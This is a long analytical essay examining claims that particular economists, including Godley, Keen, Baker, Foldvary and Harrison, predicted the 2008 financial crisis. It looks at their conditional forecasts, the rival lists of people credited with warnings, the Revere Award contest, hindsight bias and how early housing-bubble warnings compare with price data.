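Godley's team started from a projection by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on the budget. The CBO assumed that the economy would grow by an average of 2.85% a year until 2010 while the government deficit shrank. The team put these assumptions and their own estimate of the current account deficit into the three-sector equation. The remainder was the private sector's balance, which came out as a large deficit that would continue for years. To finance it, households would have to push their debt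 far above its already record level, which the team found "wildly implausible" with house prices falling.

They then ran the model again with debt levelling off relative to GDP, as it had in 1981–84, instead of rising. Growth slowed almost to zero sometime between April 2007 and 2008, then recovered to about 3% in 2009–10. By the end of the period output was about 3% lower than the CBO assumed. Unemployment rose significantly and did not come back down.

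On the official figures, the economy grew by 0.1% in 2008, very close to what Godley's team had forecast. But in 2009 output shrank by 2.6%, when the team had expected growth to recover. Growth of 2.7% in 2010 was again close to the forecast, but by then the economy was much smaller than the team had projected. Output in 2010 was only about 2% above its 2006 level, whereas growth at the CBO's rate would have put it about 12% above it. The shortfall was therefore nearly 9%, about three times what the team had calculated. The team was right about unemployment, which the Sun Journal reported was still 9.2% in the summer of 2011.

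(The good result for 2008 partly depends on when one checks. The government's estimate of growth that year was 1.1% in early 2009, −0.3% after a revision in 2011, and is 0.1% now. A forecast can go from wrong to right and back while the statisticians are still working.)

Bezemer quotes the growth figures and says that if anything they were too optimistic. He does not mention the team's caveat that the calculations "do not amount to a point forecast in which we strongly believe". The team had worked out the consequences of several assumptions that each seemed plausible. They also thought that, if the calculations were anywhere near right, the government would respond with a much larger deficit, which would keep the expansion going. So Bezemer credits them with forecasting a slump, but their forecast was conditional, and they expected policy to prevent the slump at least in part.

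The same thing happened with the team's next report, the Levy Economics Institute's *The U.S. Economy* (2007), which has the same main title as the earlier one. In November 2007, three months after the panic began, it set out two scenarios. In the "credit crunch" scenario, household borrowing fell to almost nothing over two years and output shrank for three consecutive quarters in 2008. In the "soft landing" scenario, household borrowing fell to 2.8% of GDP and business borrowing hardly fell. The authors chose these paths "very unscientifically", by looking at past crunches, because they knew of no reliable way to work out how far borrowing would drop.

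Bezemer quotes this report's prediction of a significant drop in borrowing and spending, with severe consequences for growth and unemployment. In the abstract, Godley, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2007) predict this "unless" the dollar keeps falling and the government loosens its budget, but Bezemer left out those conditions. The Levy Economics Institute also left them out of the title of its press release, *US Economy Faces at Least a Growth Recession* (2007). The following spring, the institute's *Fiscal Stimulus* (2008) cited an earlier simulation that had shown "a high probability" of recession, but kept the condition that household borrowing would slow.

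The model turned a given path of borrowing into a path for spending, output and unemployment. It also showed what the CBO's growth figures required of households, which the CBO had not examined. Both are useful, and a forecaster without the accounts could easily have missed the second. But the crisis happened because borrowing collapsed, and in both reports the authors assumed the fall in borrowing. They had good reasons, mostly to do with house prices and lenders. Somebody with an ordinary model and the same opinion about household debt would also have forecast trouble.

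Noah Smith has been much harsher on Godley. He dismissed Godley's best-known warning, the 1999 paper *Seven Unsustainable Processes*, as "basically just chartblogging", and added that anyone who predicts a crash every year or two will eventually be right. Nikiforos replied for the Levy Institute in *Not All Macro Models Failed to Predict the Crisis*, and he is clearly right that the paper was more than chartblogging. Its simulations came from a working model of the American economy that Godley had built in the 1990s.

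The 1999 paper's argument was also specific. During the 1990s the US government had moved from a large deficit to a small surplus, and the current account had gone from balance to a deficit of about 4% of GDP. The private sector had therefore gone from a surplus of 6% to a deficit of 4%. Godley wrote that if private spending returned to its normal relation to income and the government kept to its budget plans, there would be "a severe and unusually protracted recession".

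The second charge is that Godley was a stopped clock. Private spending did start to fall relative to income in 2000, but the recession that came in 2001 was mild. In a November 2007 review of its own record, the Levy team attributed the mildness to the government abandoning its budget plans. In 2001 the CBO had projected a surplus of 3.4% of GDP for 2005, but the government ran a deficit of 2.6% that year. This defence is reasonable, since Godley had said that a recession would follow if the government did not act. The team could also point to its conditional forecast from 2001 that the current account deficit would reach about 6% of GDP in 2006. By November 2006, Papadimitriou, Zezza and Hannsgen (2006), in *Can Global Imbalances Continue?*, expected that year's deficit to exceed 6.5%.

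Nikiforos goes too far when he credits the 1999 argument with both the 2001 recession and the one that began in 2007. Godley gave no date in 1999 and said he was not making a short-term forecast. One could credit a warning like this with every later recession in which private spending falls, as it does in most recessions. The housing boom also came mostly after the paper. The team deserves more credit for what it wrote from 2005 onward, when it described how lenders were packaging subprime loans and argued that households could not go on borrowing at the same rate.

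### The Danish forecasts

The evidence for the two Danish entries is weaker. In 2003, Madsen warned of a record post-war recession but did not say when it would come. Denmark's economy grew by 3.3% in 2006 and 1.6% in 2007, then shrank by 1.1% in 2008, about five years after the warning.

In 2007 Madsen predicted that Danish house prices would fall by up to 40%. They peaked in the third quarter of that year and were down 12% by the end of 2008, when Bezemer's figures end. These figures support Madsen's prediction on direction and timing, but they can't show that the predicted size was wrong, because a 12% fall is within "up to 40%".

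Bezemer took Madsen's earlier remarks from a Danish business newspaper, which collected them in December 2008 in a feature on what "the housing crisis prophet" had said. A journalist assembling such a feature has no reason to include the remarks that turned out badly. The translator was Jens Sørensen, who had written his thesis under Madsen's supervision. None of this makes the quotations false. It does mean that the Danish pair are not two independent cases, and that one of them supplied some of the evidence for the other. (Hudson, whom Bezemer also thanks for his help, at least has his own articles to stand on.)

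### The case of Steve Keen

Keen has claimed more foresight for himself than anyone else on the list, and his claims have drawn the closest scrutiny. They rest on a 1995 model and a series of public warnings that began in December 2005.

The model builds on one by the economist Richard Goodwin, in which employment and wages chase each other in cycles. When employment is high, workers win higher wages. These cut into profits, so firms invest less, output grows more slowly, and employment falls until wages fall behind and profits recover. Goodwin's firms invest exactly what they earn. Keen let them invest more than that in good times and borrow the difference:

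change in debt = investment − profit

profit = output − wages − interest on debt

Suppose firms earn a profit of 10 after interest and invest 14, borrowing the other 4. At an interest rate of 5%, the loan adds 0.2 a year to their interest bill. This reduces their later profits, so they will have to borrow more to make the same investment again. In Keen's simulations, the economy settled down when the interest rate was 3%. At 4.6%, the cycles in employment became smaller for a time, as if the economy were becoming more stable, but debt kept building up and the economy then collapsed. Keen ended the 1995 paper by warning against treating a quiet period as anything but a "lull before the storm".

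This result resembles the years before 2007, when inflation and unemployment were unusually steady and private debt was rising. But the paper doesn't specify a date or a country. The model has no prices, as Keen acknowledges, and it also has no mortgages. Only firms borrow in its equations, and they do so to invest, whereas the trouble in 2007 came from loans to households for existing or newly built houses. The model shows how debt can wreck an economy that looks calm, but to make a forecast Keen had to look at actual debt figures and use his judgement.

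Keen did this in public, mainly about Australia. In December 2005 he wrote an expert opinion on what a certain kind of lending would do to the Australian economy. He then gave radio interviews and, from November 2006, published regular reports on debt. In April 2007 he worked through an example. Australia's GDP was $1,001 billion and private debt had grown by $202 billion in a year, so total spending on goods and assets was about $1,200 billion. If debt grew at the same pace as GDP the next year, GDP would be $1,075 billion, new debt $115 billion, and total spending $1,190 billion. Spending would fall even though income and debt both rose. The reasoning is the same as Godley's, and Keen said the timing was "next to impossible" to predict.

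Bezemer relies on Keen's forecast, made in a December 2006 interview, that Australia might already be in recession. Keen added that a boom in trade with China had more than made up for the domestic downturn. As evidence that Keen was right, Bezemer cites the IMF's January 2009 cut to its forecast for Australian growth that year, from 1.8% to −0.2%, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's cut to its own forecast in May, to −1.0%.

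These were only forecasts, and they came from the kind of official institutions whose failures take up much of his paper. Those institutions were wrong again. Australian output grew in 2009, and the country came through the crisis without two successive quarters of falling output, the usual definition of a recession there, so Keen's prediction of an Australian recession was a false positive.

Keen's forecast for Australian house prices was also wrong. In November 2008 he bet Rory Robertson, an interest-rate strategist at the bank Macquarie, that they would fall by 40%. A year later they were at a record high, and Keen had lost the bet.

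Most of Smith's *What does it mean to have "predicted the crisis"?* is about Keen's record. Smith found no forecast by Keen of the American housing bubble or the collapse of American finance, but he accepts that Keen warned in 2005 of a global recession. He objects that Keen's 1995 model ends with nobody employed and infinite debt relative to output, which has never happened. He adds that the model collapses only when interest rates are high, and that rates were historically low when the crisis began. Keen could answer the last point. Two mathematicians who studied the model found that it can settle into collapse when the real interest rate is above the economy's growth rate, so a historically low rate could still be too high. But someone would have to show that the real rate was above the growth rate in 2007.

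Smith is wrong that a forecaster who is right half the time is no more informative than a coin flip. Crashes happen far less than half the time, so someone whose crash warnings came true half the time would be well worth listening to. The bigger problem is that Smith bases Keen's success rate on one success (the global recession) and one failure (the Australian crash), and two cases are far too few to establish anyone's success rate. Smith also mentions a website according to which Keen was already predicting a global recession in 1995. If this refers to the paper, it shouldn't be counted as either a false positive or a success, because the paper contains no forecast.

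In 2014, a blogger on the website Fabius Maximus examined the evidence that Keen had foreseen the crisis. Keen had linked to Bezemer's VoxEU column as proof, but Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* pointed out that the only work by Keen cited in the column was written after the crash. Keen replied with seven more items. Five dated from October 2008 or later, or had no clear date within 2008, and one from February 2008 only reproduced a graph of his. The last was the interview of December 2006, which the blogger judged to be a general warning about debt, of a kind that was "common as dirt", with no date and no mention of failing banks.

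This criticism of the interview is too harsh, because "may already be in one" is about as definite a date as a forecaster can give, even though it was wrong. Keen then produced better evidence, including the expert opinion from 2005 and the calculation from April 2007, and complained, with some justification, that the blogger had not looked for it. But the blogger was right that articles from the autumn of 2008 cannot show that anyone foresaw the events of that autumn.

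Keen's final position, in Fabius Maximus' *More debate about who predicted the Great Recession, and lessons learned* (2014), is more modest than his reputation suggests. He says his theory let him predict that a crisis was inevitable and would start when the growth of private debt slowed, but not when that would happen. He fully concedes that he was wrong about Australian house prices. He says he had the right cause but the wrong direction, because Australians did not cut back their debts as Americans did. He had also not allowed for low interest rates, foreign buyers, and a policy that let pension funds borrow to buy houses.

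That list shows how much Keen needed to know besides the level of debt. Australia and America both had heavy private debt and expensive houses, but only America had a housing crash. A theory that debt growth must eventually slow cannot predict which country would crash unless it also explains what makes people stop borrowing.

Keen would rather ask whether economic theories had any explanation of how a crisis could occur. He suggests giving one point each to the Austrians and the followers of Hyman Minsky, the economist whose ideas underlie his model, and none to neoclassical economics. An explanation is certainly better than none, but this score leaves out false positives and gives equal marks to two schools that blame different things. A point is also easy to earn, since, as Smith notes, even a simple neoclassical growth model has a possible outcome in which the economy collapses.

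### What is left of the claim

Bezemer succeeded in refuting the idea that no one saw trouble coming. Baker, Godley and Roubini published their reasoning before the recession, and anyone could have read and challenged it. Officials who said afterwards that nobody had warned them of a housing-led recession were wrong.

The lack of mortgage debt in the Macroeconomic Advisers model is a good reason to put debt into economic models, as Bezemer argues, but not a reason to prefer Godley's kind of model to an equilibrium model with debt added. Bezemer reports that the OECD was already planning a new model with consistent accounts of wealth when the crisis came.

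## Why do other lists name different people?

Several other people have drawn up lists like Bezemer's, but their lists differ from his and from each other. The compilers had different ideas about what deserved credit, and some had friends to defend or a school of economics to promote.

### The Revere Award

In 2010 the *Real-World Economics Review*, a journal critical of mainstream economics, held two contests on its blog. The Dynamite Prize was for the economists most responsible for the crash, and the Revere Award was for the three who had given the best warning of it. The Revere Award is named after Paul Revere, who rode at night in 1775 to warn American rebels that the British army was coming.

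The Revere Award's organisers called for nominations of economists "who first and most cogently warned of the coming calamity" (Centre for Policy Development, *Steve Keen nominated for the Revere Award*, 2010). Readers nominated 97 people. A group of the blog's contributors, whose names the organisers did not publish, then chose a shortlist of twelve.

Mason Gaffney (2011), in *An Award for Calling the Crash*, quotes the organisers' four criteria. The prediction had to come from economic theory rather than whim or luck, other people had to be able to repeat it with similar data, and the forecaster had to have made it in public. The methods behind it also had to be likely to help economics develop, a criterion unrelated to whether the prediction came true. Unlike Bezemer, the organisers did not ask for a date or for an explanation of how falling house prices would cause a recession.

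More than 2,500 people voted online, each for up to three names. The organisers believed that most voters were economists who subscribed to the journal. *Keen, Roubini and Baker win Revere Award for Economics*, a press release that Gerald Levy forwarded to a mailing list, gives the results (Levy, 2010). Keen won with 1,152 votes, followed by Roubini with 566. Baker came third with 495, 15 more than Joseph Stiglitz. So fewer than half of the voters chose Keen, and fewer than one in five chose Baker.

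Under the ballot's wording, voters had to pick the economists who "first and most clearly anticipated" the collapse and whose work was also most likely to prevent another one. Someone who liked Stiglitz's views on regulation therefore had a reason to vote for him whatever he had forecast. But when the journal's editor, Edward Fullbrook, announced the result, he described it only as a verdict on who had warned first and most cogently. He also made the untestable claim that the world would have avoided the collapse if its leaders had listened to any of the finalists.

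The most precise forecasts did not get the most votes. Obserwator Finansowy's *Two Timelines for the Global Financial Collapse* reproduces the organisers' timeline of the finalists' warnings. In 2006 the financier George Soros said he expected the American recession "to occur in 2007 not 2006", and it began in December 2007. In October 2006 Stiglitz said the economy would only slow down if the government managed things well, but could go into recession if it didn't. Almost any outcome except a boom would have fitted that forecast. Stiglitz got 480 votes and Soros got 262.

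Ann Pettifor, a writer on international debt who got 435 votes, warned in 2003 that the next great debt crisis was likely to be in America. She also said that a financial crisis would become appreciably more likely if defaults reached 2% of the value of all debt. This conditional forecast is more specific than most of the warnings in the timeline, but it has no date.

### Who is on which list

David Warsh, an economics journalist, published five names in his online column under the title "Pantheon of Prescients". A blogger at the Levy Institute, in Multiplier Effect's *Who are these guys?*, compared them with the three Revere winners and found only Roubini on both lists. The overlap is a little larger if one uses the whole Revere shortlist:

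| Names | Bezemer's twelve | Revere shortlist | Warsh's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Michael Hudson, Steve Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen, Kurt Richebächer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fred Harrison, Eric Janszen, Peter Schiff, Jens Kjaer Sørensen | Yes | No | No |
| Paul Krugman, Ann Pettifor, George Soros, Joseph Stiglitz | No | Yes | No |
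| Raghuram Rajan, Kenneth Rogoff, William White | No | No | Yes |

Eight of Bezemer's twelve are on the Revere shortlist. The other four were a commentator, an investor, a stockbroker and a graduate student, so the rule that nominees had to be economists may explain why they are missing. But the organisers read the rule broadly enough to include Soros, whom they called a "legendary financier" in the announcement copied in Tax Research UK's *Shortlist for the Revere Award for Economics*.

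They also wrote in that announcement that "numerous non-neoclassical economists" had foreseen the crisis, and they hoped the award would encourage other people to use the same methods. The award was partly meant to promote a school of thought, or at least to oppose the dominant one. But they also included Krugman and Stiglitz, who have both won the Nobel prize in economics and are not outsiders.

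Warsh's list looks a lot like a list of the economists whom other economists admired after the crisis. All five people on it had high professional standing. Rajan and Rogoff had each been chief economist of the IMF, and White had held a senior post at the Bank for International Settlements. Bezemer had rejected Rajan for giving no date, but Warsh evidently did not mind. The leading names in a 2011 poll of economists, described in *The contemporary Keynes*, were Rajan, Shiller, Rogoff, Barry Eichengreen and Roubini. Four of them are on Warsh's list. The article praises Rogoff's academic citations and Eichengreen's histories of the gold standard, so the respondents were probably judging ideas in general, not forecasts.

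Investors credited different people. In *Everybody Predicted the Financial Crisis* (Elfenbein, 2010), the portfolio manager Eddy Elfenbein complains about a *BusinessWeek* article on people who had supposedly predicted the crisis. He names twelve of them, mostly fund managers, market strategists and newsletter writers, and only Roubini and Schiff are also on Bezemer's list. He says none of the twelve was right, though he thinks Roubini came closest. That verdict is too sweeping, and he quotes no forecasts to support it.

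A post from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, shows how hard it is to settle which school did best. The IEA (2013) list includes Baker, Keen, Roubini, Harrison and several Austrians, and the writer concludes that nearly everyone who gave a good warning was some distance from the mainstream. The writer accepts that Andrew Lilico, an economist who considers himself orthodox, also belongs on the list, but calls him "eclectic". The writer treats White similarly because he drew on Austrian ideas while working for a mainstream institution. If economists no longer count as orthodox once they borrow an idea from another school, the mainstream can never get any credit. One reader commented that survivorship bias affects all such arguments, and asked whether anyone had sorted predictions by school *before* checking the outcomes.

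### The economist who named 2008

Gaffney, an economist at the University of California, Riverside, thought the Revere organisers had left out the person with the best claim, Fred Foldvary. In a 1997 article in the *American Journal of Economics and Sociology*, Foldvary predicted that "the next major bust" would come "around 2008" unless something on the scale of a global war got in the way.

Foldvary arrived at 2008 by adding 18 years to the 1990 downturn. He belonged to a small group of economists who follow Henry George, the nineteenth-century American writer who wanted governments to tax land instead of work. They believe that land drives booms and busts, because nobody can make more of it when its price rises. Foldvary combined this with the Austrian school's view that cheap credit leads to bad investments.

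In his account, low interest rates and growing incomes push up the price of land. Speculators notice and start buying, which pushes the price up further. Eventually land costs more than the people who want to build or live on it can afford. Interest rates rise as well, construction stops, building workers lose their jobs, and the economy falls into recession.

The 18-year figure comes mainly from Homer Hoyt's 1933 study of a century of land values in Chicago. Harrison, who is on Bezemer's list, later looked for the same pattern in other countries. He divided the cycle into about 14 years of rising prices and four of slump and recovery.

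Thirteen people nominated Foldvary for the Revere Award, including Gaffney and two who used obvious pseudonyms. When the shortlist came out without him, Foldvary asked why in the blog's comments. The only answer came from another commenter, who wrote that his papers "read like those of a crank". Other readers were angry about the omission of Nassim Taleb, who had written in 2007 that the mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite". The government had to take it over in 2008.

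Gaffney also pointed out that the blog listed the websites of two of the winners, Keen and Baker, among its "Family Links". These links do not show that anyone rigged the vote, in which thousands of people took part. They matter more for the shortlist, which unnamed contributors to the blog had drawn up in private. Outsiders had no way to know whether Keen or Baker had friends among those contributors or had helped draw up the shortlist themselves.

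But Gaffney was not a neutral judge either, as he acknowledged, and the group that complained about a "family" was fairly close itself. Foldvary was a long-time friend of Gaffney's and a co-editor of *Econ Journal Watch*, which published the protest. Daniel Klein, one of the thirteen nominators, had edited a book with Foldvary. Another nominator, Edward Dodson, writes in *Review of the Book Boom Bust* (Dodson, 2005) that he had supplied Harrison with data on the American economy for years, and that Gaffney and Harrison had written a book together.

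Gaffney's comparison with the winners is also unfair. He writes that the "lull before the storm" passage in Keen's 1995 paper is apparently the closest Keen came to predicting the crash, and he judges Baker by a report from 2002. The press release announcing the award also cited Keen's public warnings from December 2005 and quoted Baker's forecast of a recession in 2007, but Gaffney mentions neither.

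Still, the organisers treated Foldvary badly. He was an economist, he had published his reasoning, and he had predicted when this bust would come. On their own criteria he had a better claim to a place than Stiglitz. Perhaps they felt that a forecast made by adding 18 years to 1990 would do little for the development of economics, but they never said so.

### What a date from a cycle is worth

Foldvary's forecast deserves some credit. He made it publicly, eleven years early, and the cause he gave, a boom and bust in land, turned out to be important. Gaffney says Foldvary made one big prediction and kept to it, which distinguishes him from people who expect a crash every year. His date, "around 2008", was also right for both the panic and the recession.

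But a single success is weak evidence that the cycle exists. Suppose that big busts come at random, once every 18 years on average. Someone who guessed 2008, and counted anything from 2007 to 2009 as a success, would have had about a 16% chance of being right. Forecasters who believed in a 15-year or a 20-year cycle would have named 2005 or 2010 by the same method, and nobody would now remember the ones who were wrong.

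The cycle is also less regular than its name suggests. Foldvary describes two exceptions to the 18-year period in his 2007 booklet, *Depression of 2008*. He also says that inflation-adjusted American property prices fell in 1973, 1990 and 2006, which are 17 and 16 years apart. In *Real Estate Cycle on Schedule as Manufacturing Falls* (Foldvary, 2006), he wrote that the next recession was most likely in 2008 but could come in 2007 or after 2008. The theory gives good reasons why a land boom should end, but it doesn't explain why the boom should take 18 years to end rather than 12 or 25. The 18-year figure comes from a small number of past cycles.

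The date also depends on where one starts counting. Harrison used the same 18-year cycle as Foldvary, and predicted in a 1997 book a frenzy in the land market by 2007, then a collapse and "the global depression of 2010". Foldvary had counted from the start of the previous downturn in 1990. Adding 18 years to 1992, the bottom of Britain's recession, gives Harrison's date of 2010.

Harrison was right about the British housing market, where prices peaked in late 2007, and it was impressive that he said so ten years ahead. But he was wrong about the depression, because by 2010 the American recession had already ended and output was growing.

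Neither man could have known in 1997 about the subprime loans of the next decade or the banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles, most of which did not exist yet. They expected a land boom to end in a recession, but they could not have told anyone in 2006 which banks were in danger or that investors would suddenly stop lending to them.

### The next turn of the cycle

The best test of a proposed cycle is whether it repeats, and both men have made a prediction for the current one. *The Depression of 2026* (Foldvary, 2012) predicted that American property would peak around 2024 and named 2026 as the most likely year for the next great recession. Foldvary, who died in 2021, allowed that shocks from abroad could change the timing. He also thought the recession would be much worse than 2008, because the US government would have borrowed so much that it could no longer raise the money to rescue financial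 firms.

In June 2026 Harrison repeated his own version in the Systemic Risk Centre's *Rent induced Recessions*. He wrote that house prices should stop rising in 2026 and that a recession should follow in 2028. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts, expected British house prices to keep rising until 2029.

By early December 2026 the United States had not suffered a collapse of the kind Foldvary described. A milder recession is harder to rule out, because the committee that dates American recessions can take a year to announce one.

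House prices have fallen sharply in Australia, one of the countries where Harrison says he found the cycle. Home values across the five largest cities were down 8.5% from their April peak, according to MacroBusiness' *Australian house prices are now forecast to crash* (2026), published on 4 November. A fund manager quoted in MacroBusiness' *Australia's "worst ever" housing crash beckons* (2026) calculated that prices were falling at 16% a year and called it the worst crash since 1980.

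The 2026 fall fits Harrison's cycle, but it is not much evidence that the cycle works in Australia. The cycle called for Australian prices to fall in 2009, but they reached a record high that year and Keen lost his bet. Halfway through the next cycle, when prices should have been rising, they fell by 8.6% from a peak in November 2017, a drop similar in size to the one in 2026.

The two men's dates also make it fairly likely that one of them will look right about the United States. If we allow a year either side of 2026 and 2028, a recession that starts any time from 2025 to 2029 would fit. Even if big busts came at random, once every 18 years on average, one would begin in a five-year period about a quarter of the time.

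### How claims grow after the event

People tend to make forecasts sound more accurate when they retell them. A biographical note below Foldvary's 2012 article says that he predicted "the exact timing" of the 2008 depression. He had written "around 2008", with a condition attached. Gaffney moves the date of the forecast back to about 1995, reasoning that scholarly articles usually take at least two years to appear in print.

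Harrison's date changed more. In *Bust will follow boom* (2005), he wrote that property prices around the world would start to fall in three years and that a global depression would follow in 2010. His book *Boom Bust*, published the same year, has "the Depression of 2010" in its subtitle, and Peddle, in *Review of Fred Harrison Boom Bust* (2005), read it as predicting that the global property market would collapse around 2010.

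Harrison's more accurate forecast was for a turn in late 2007 or early 2008. Bezemer dated it to 2005 in his table, although he credited it to the second edition. The notice for that edition in the IEA's *Boom Bust* already mentions the run on the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007. Harrison may well have written the forecast earlier, but readers of the new edition got it only weeks or months before the turn, if not after it. By 2026, Harrison was describing his 1997 forecast as a peak in house prices in 2007 "followed by a severe recession", without mentioning 2010.

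Selective quotation has a similar effect. In the press release for the Revere Award, the organisers quoted Baker's statement that falling consumption and housing investment would "likely push the economy into recession", but left out his figure for output, which was badly wrong. The quotation is accurate, but a reader who sees only that part will think Baker's forecast was better than it was. Some years later, the accountants' magazine INTHEBLACK printed much the same sentence in *6 economists who predicted the global financial crisis*.

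People who compile lists also copy from each other. In a note at the end of the Revere timeline, the organisers acknowledge making "much use" of Bezemer's paper. Their entry on Godley even reproduces a typing error from it, "resulting form the house price decline". They also seem to have known little about Madsen, since they placed his employer, Monash University, in Denmark instead of Australia. The Revere shortlist shares eight names with Bezemer's list, but the organisers probably relied heavily on his search, so the overlap does not mean that two separate searches found the same people.

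People who gave no warning can even get credit for one. Baker wrote a short post, *Larry Summers Missed Crisis* (Baker), because he thought a newspaper column by Shiller might mislead readers into believing that Lawrence Summers, then a senior adviser to President Obama, had warned of the crisis. Baker remembered Summers as one of the "high priests of the everything is just fine school".

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was once you know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell some readers how the war ended. He split the others into groups and told each group that a different one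 of the four outcomes had really happened, so most of them got a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

People who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told did. They did this even when the outcome was false, so they could not have been drawing on real knowledge of the war. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description were important. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still rated it as too likely.

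Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

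Forecasters and the people who judge them can both make this mistake. An analyst who thought in 2005 that a crash had a one in five chance may sincerely remember having expected one. When the Revere voters read Keen's sentence about a lull before the storm, it was 2010 and they already knew about the crisis. In 1995 that sentence would have been much harder to tell apart from all the other warnings that good times do not last.

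## Does a warning count if it came years early or named the wrong cause?

Several people warned about American housing in 2002 and 2003. Anyone who acted on the warnings at the time had to watch prices rise for another three or four years before they peaked, though admirers of these forecasters treat the early date as a sign of exceptional foresight.

### Three early warnings

Baker (2002), in *The Run-Up in Home Prices*, calculated that American house prices had risen nearly 30% more than inflation since 1995, while rents had risen just under 10% more. Incomes, population and interest rates didn't seem to explain the gap, so Baker concluded that there was a bubble. He expected prices to fall by 11–22%. In the worse case, lost spending and house building would come to 2.9% of GDP and unemployment would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. A wave of mortgage defaults would also put "serious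 stress" on the banks. (So Noah Smith was roughly right to remember Baker writing about bank trouble in 2002.)

That November John Cassidy, a journalist at *The New Yorker*, published "The Next Crash", whose subtitle asked whether housing was a bubble about to burst. In May 2003 *The Economist* published the survey that predicted housing bubbles would burst "within the next year or so". Woodall (2003), who wrote the survey, suggested in *House of cards* that the market was already cooling in London, New York and Amsterdam.

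Two national home price indexes on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, show what happened next. The *S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index (DISCONTINUED)* has the quarterly figures that people were watching during the slump, and the *All-Transactions House Price Index for the United States* has the government's figures.

| Warning | Old Case-Shiller: rise from warning to peak | Old Case-Shiller: low point compared with warning | Government index: rise from warning to peak | Government index: low point compared with warning |
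|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, August 2002 | +51% | −2% | +40% | +13% |
| Cassidy, November 2002 | +48% | −3% | +38% | +12% |
| *The Economist*, May 2003 | +42% | −7% | +34% | +9% |

The old Case-Shiller index fell 34.6% from its peak, and the government index fell 19%. On Case-Shiller, prices fell back to their level when Baker gave his warning, but only for three quarters in 2011 and 2012, about nine years after the warning. On the government index, prices never fell back to their level at the time of any of the three warnings.

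S&P Dow Jones Indices announced in February 2012 that average home prices were back to their late-2002 level. A revision of the Case-Shiller index two years later cut the measured fall in prices from 34.6% to 26.7%, according to Calculated Risk's *Lawler* (2014). The housing economist Tom Lawler thought the most likely reason was wider coverage, because the old index had no data for several states, including Indiana and Wisconsin. David Stiff, the index's economist, told National Mortgage News (*Case-Shiller Redo Shows Less Severe U.S. Home-Price Slump*) that the new data excluded more sales of repossessed homes. Lawler doubted that this was the main cause, because the revision also made the boom smaller, and there were few such sales then.

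A fall of 26.7% cancels an earlier rise of up to 36%. Prices had probably risen by more than that since Baker's and Cassidy's warnings, in which case they never fell back to where they were when the warnings were made. The rise since *The Economist*'s warning was too close to 36% to tell whether the same is true there.

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, whereas Baker expected prices to fall "in real terms, and possibly in nominal terms", until they returned to their old level relative to rents. Consumer prices rose by about 26% between the summer of 2002 and early 2012. After inflation, house prices at the bottom of the slump were therefore lower than when Baker wrote by about 22% on the old Case-Shiller index and about 11% on the government one, which are the two ends of his range.

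This is a success for the comparison with rents. If prices eventually return to their old relation to rents, one can estimate where they will end up without knowing how high they will go first. But it's a generous test, because the range was wide and the wait was nearly ten years. Baker had expected price growth to slow "in the months ahead" and then turn into a fall. Instead it sped up, and on the old Case-Shiller index prices rose almost 10% in the year after the paper and more than 14% the year after that.

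### The cost of listening

*The Economist*'s forecast caused an argument in January 2010, after one of the magazine's bloggers cited the 2003 survey as proof that the magazine had been right about housing. Sumner, an economist at Bentley University, replied in *Free Exchange, Round two* that the magazine had predicted a 10% fall in American prices over four years, and that prices had instead risen by about 30%. (The survey's figure was a fall of 15–20% after inflation, which comes to roughly 10% in money terms over four years of normal inflation.) The two indexes show slightly larger rises over those four years, of 34% and 36%.

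Some of Sumner's readers answered that prices had risen for three years and started to fall in the fourth, so the magazine was right in the end. Sumner asked whether anyone would take him seriously if he predicted a crash in share prices within four years and then wanted credit for one that came later.

The magazine's blogger had also argued that the forecast could not have been luck, because it came with good reasons. Sumner compared this to a football fan who predicts that his team will lose its first playoff game because the quarterback is inexperienced and the star runner is injured. The team wins every game until the Super Bowl, then loses because the quarterback is nervous and the team can't run the ball. The fan will say he knew it all along, even though he had predicted a loss in the first game.

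The comparison is a good one, but it overlooks that Baker's reasons became stronger while his forecast was going wrong. House prices rose faster than rents, so the increases were not evidence that houses were worth more. The fan should have changed his mind, because each win was evidence that the quarterback could cope with pressure.

Ireland shows the difficulty of judging a forecast over a fixed period. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that *The Economist* expected Irish house prices to fall by 20% over four years. Prices peaked in 2007, about when the four years ran out, and then roughly halved. A buyer who waited four years and then gave up on the forecast would have bought near the peak.

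Cassidy's record annoyed an investor who had bought American shares shortly before the crash. In the blog post *Bogus Boasts of Bubble Cassandras* (2008), the investor calculated that someone who had bought a house when Cassidy's article came out was still up by nearly 40% in December 2008. That figure is far too high for the whole country, since the old Case-Shiller index had risen by about 8%. But the owner could also have sold for much more at times over several of the years in between.

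The same post points out that Cassidy had called American shares a bubble in August 1998, and that the S&P 500 then rose another 43% by March 2000. But the index first fell by more than a tenth within two weeks of the article, after Russia defaulted on its debts. The post is therefore wrong to say that anyone who bet against shares on the day of the article would have waited until 2002 to make a profit. Someone who acted on Cassidy's warning could have made a quick profit or a ruinous loss, depending on when they closed the bet.

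### What economists thought during the boom

In September 2010 Gerardi, Foote and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, published *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, a review of what their profession had written about house prices. They concentrated on academic work from 2004 to 2006, the height of the boom, but included a few earlier warnings. They sorted the economists into pessimists, who expected prices to fall; optimists, who thought the high prices made sense; and agnostics, who declined to judge. The agnostics were the largest group.

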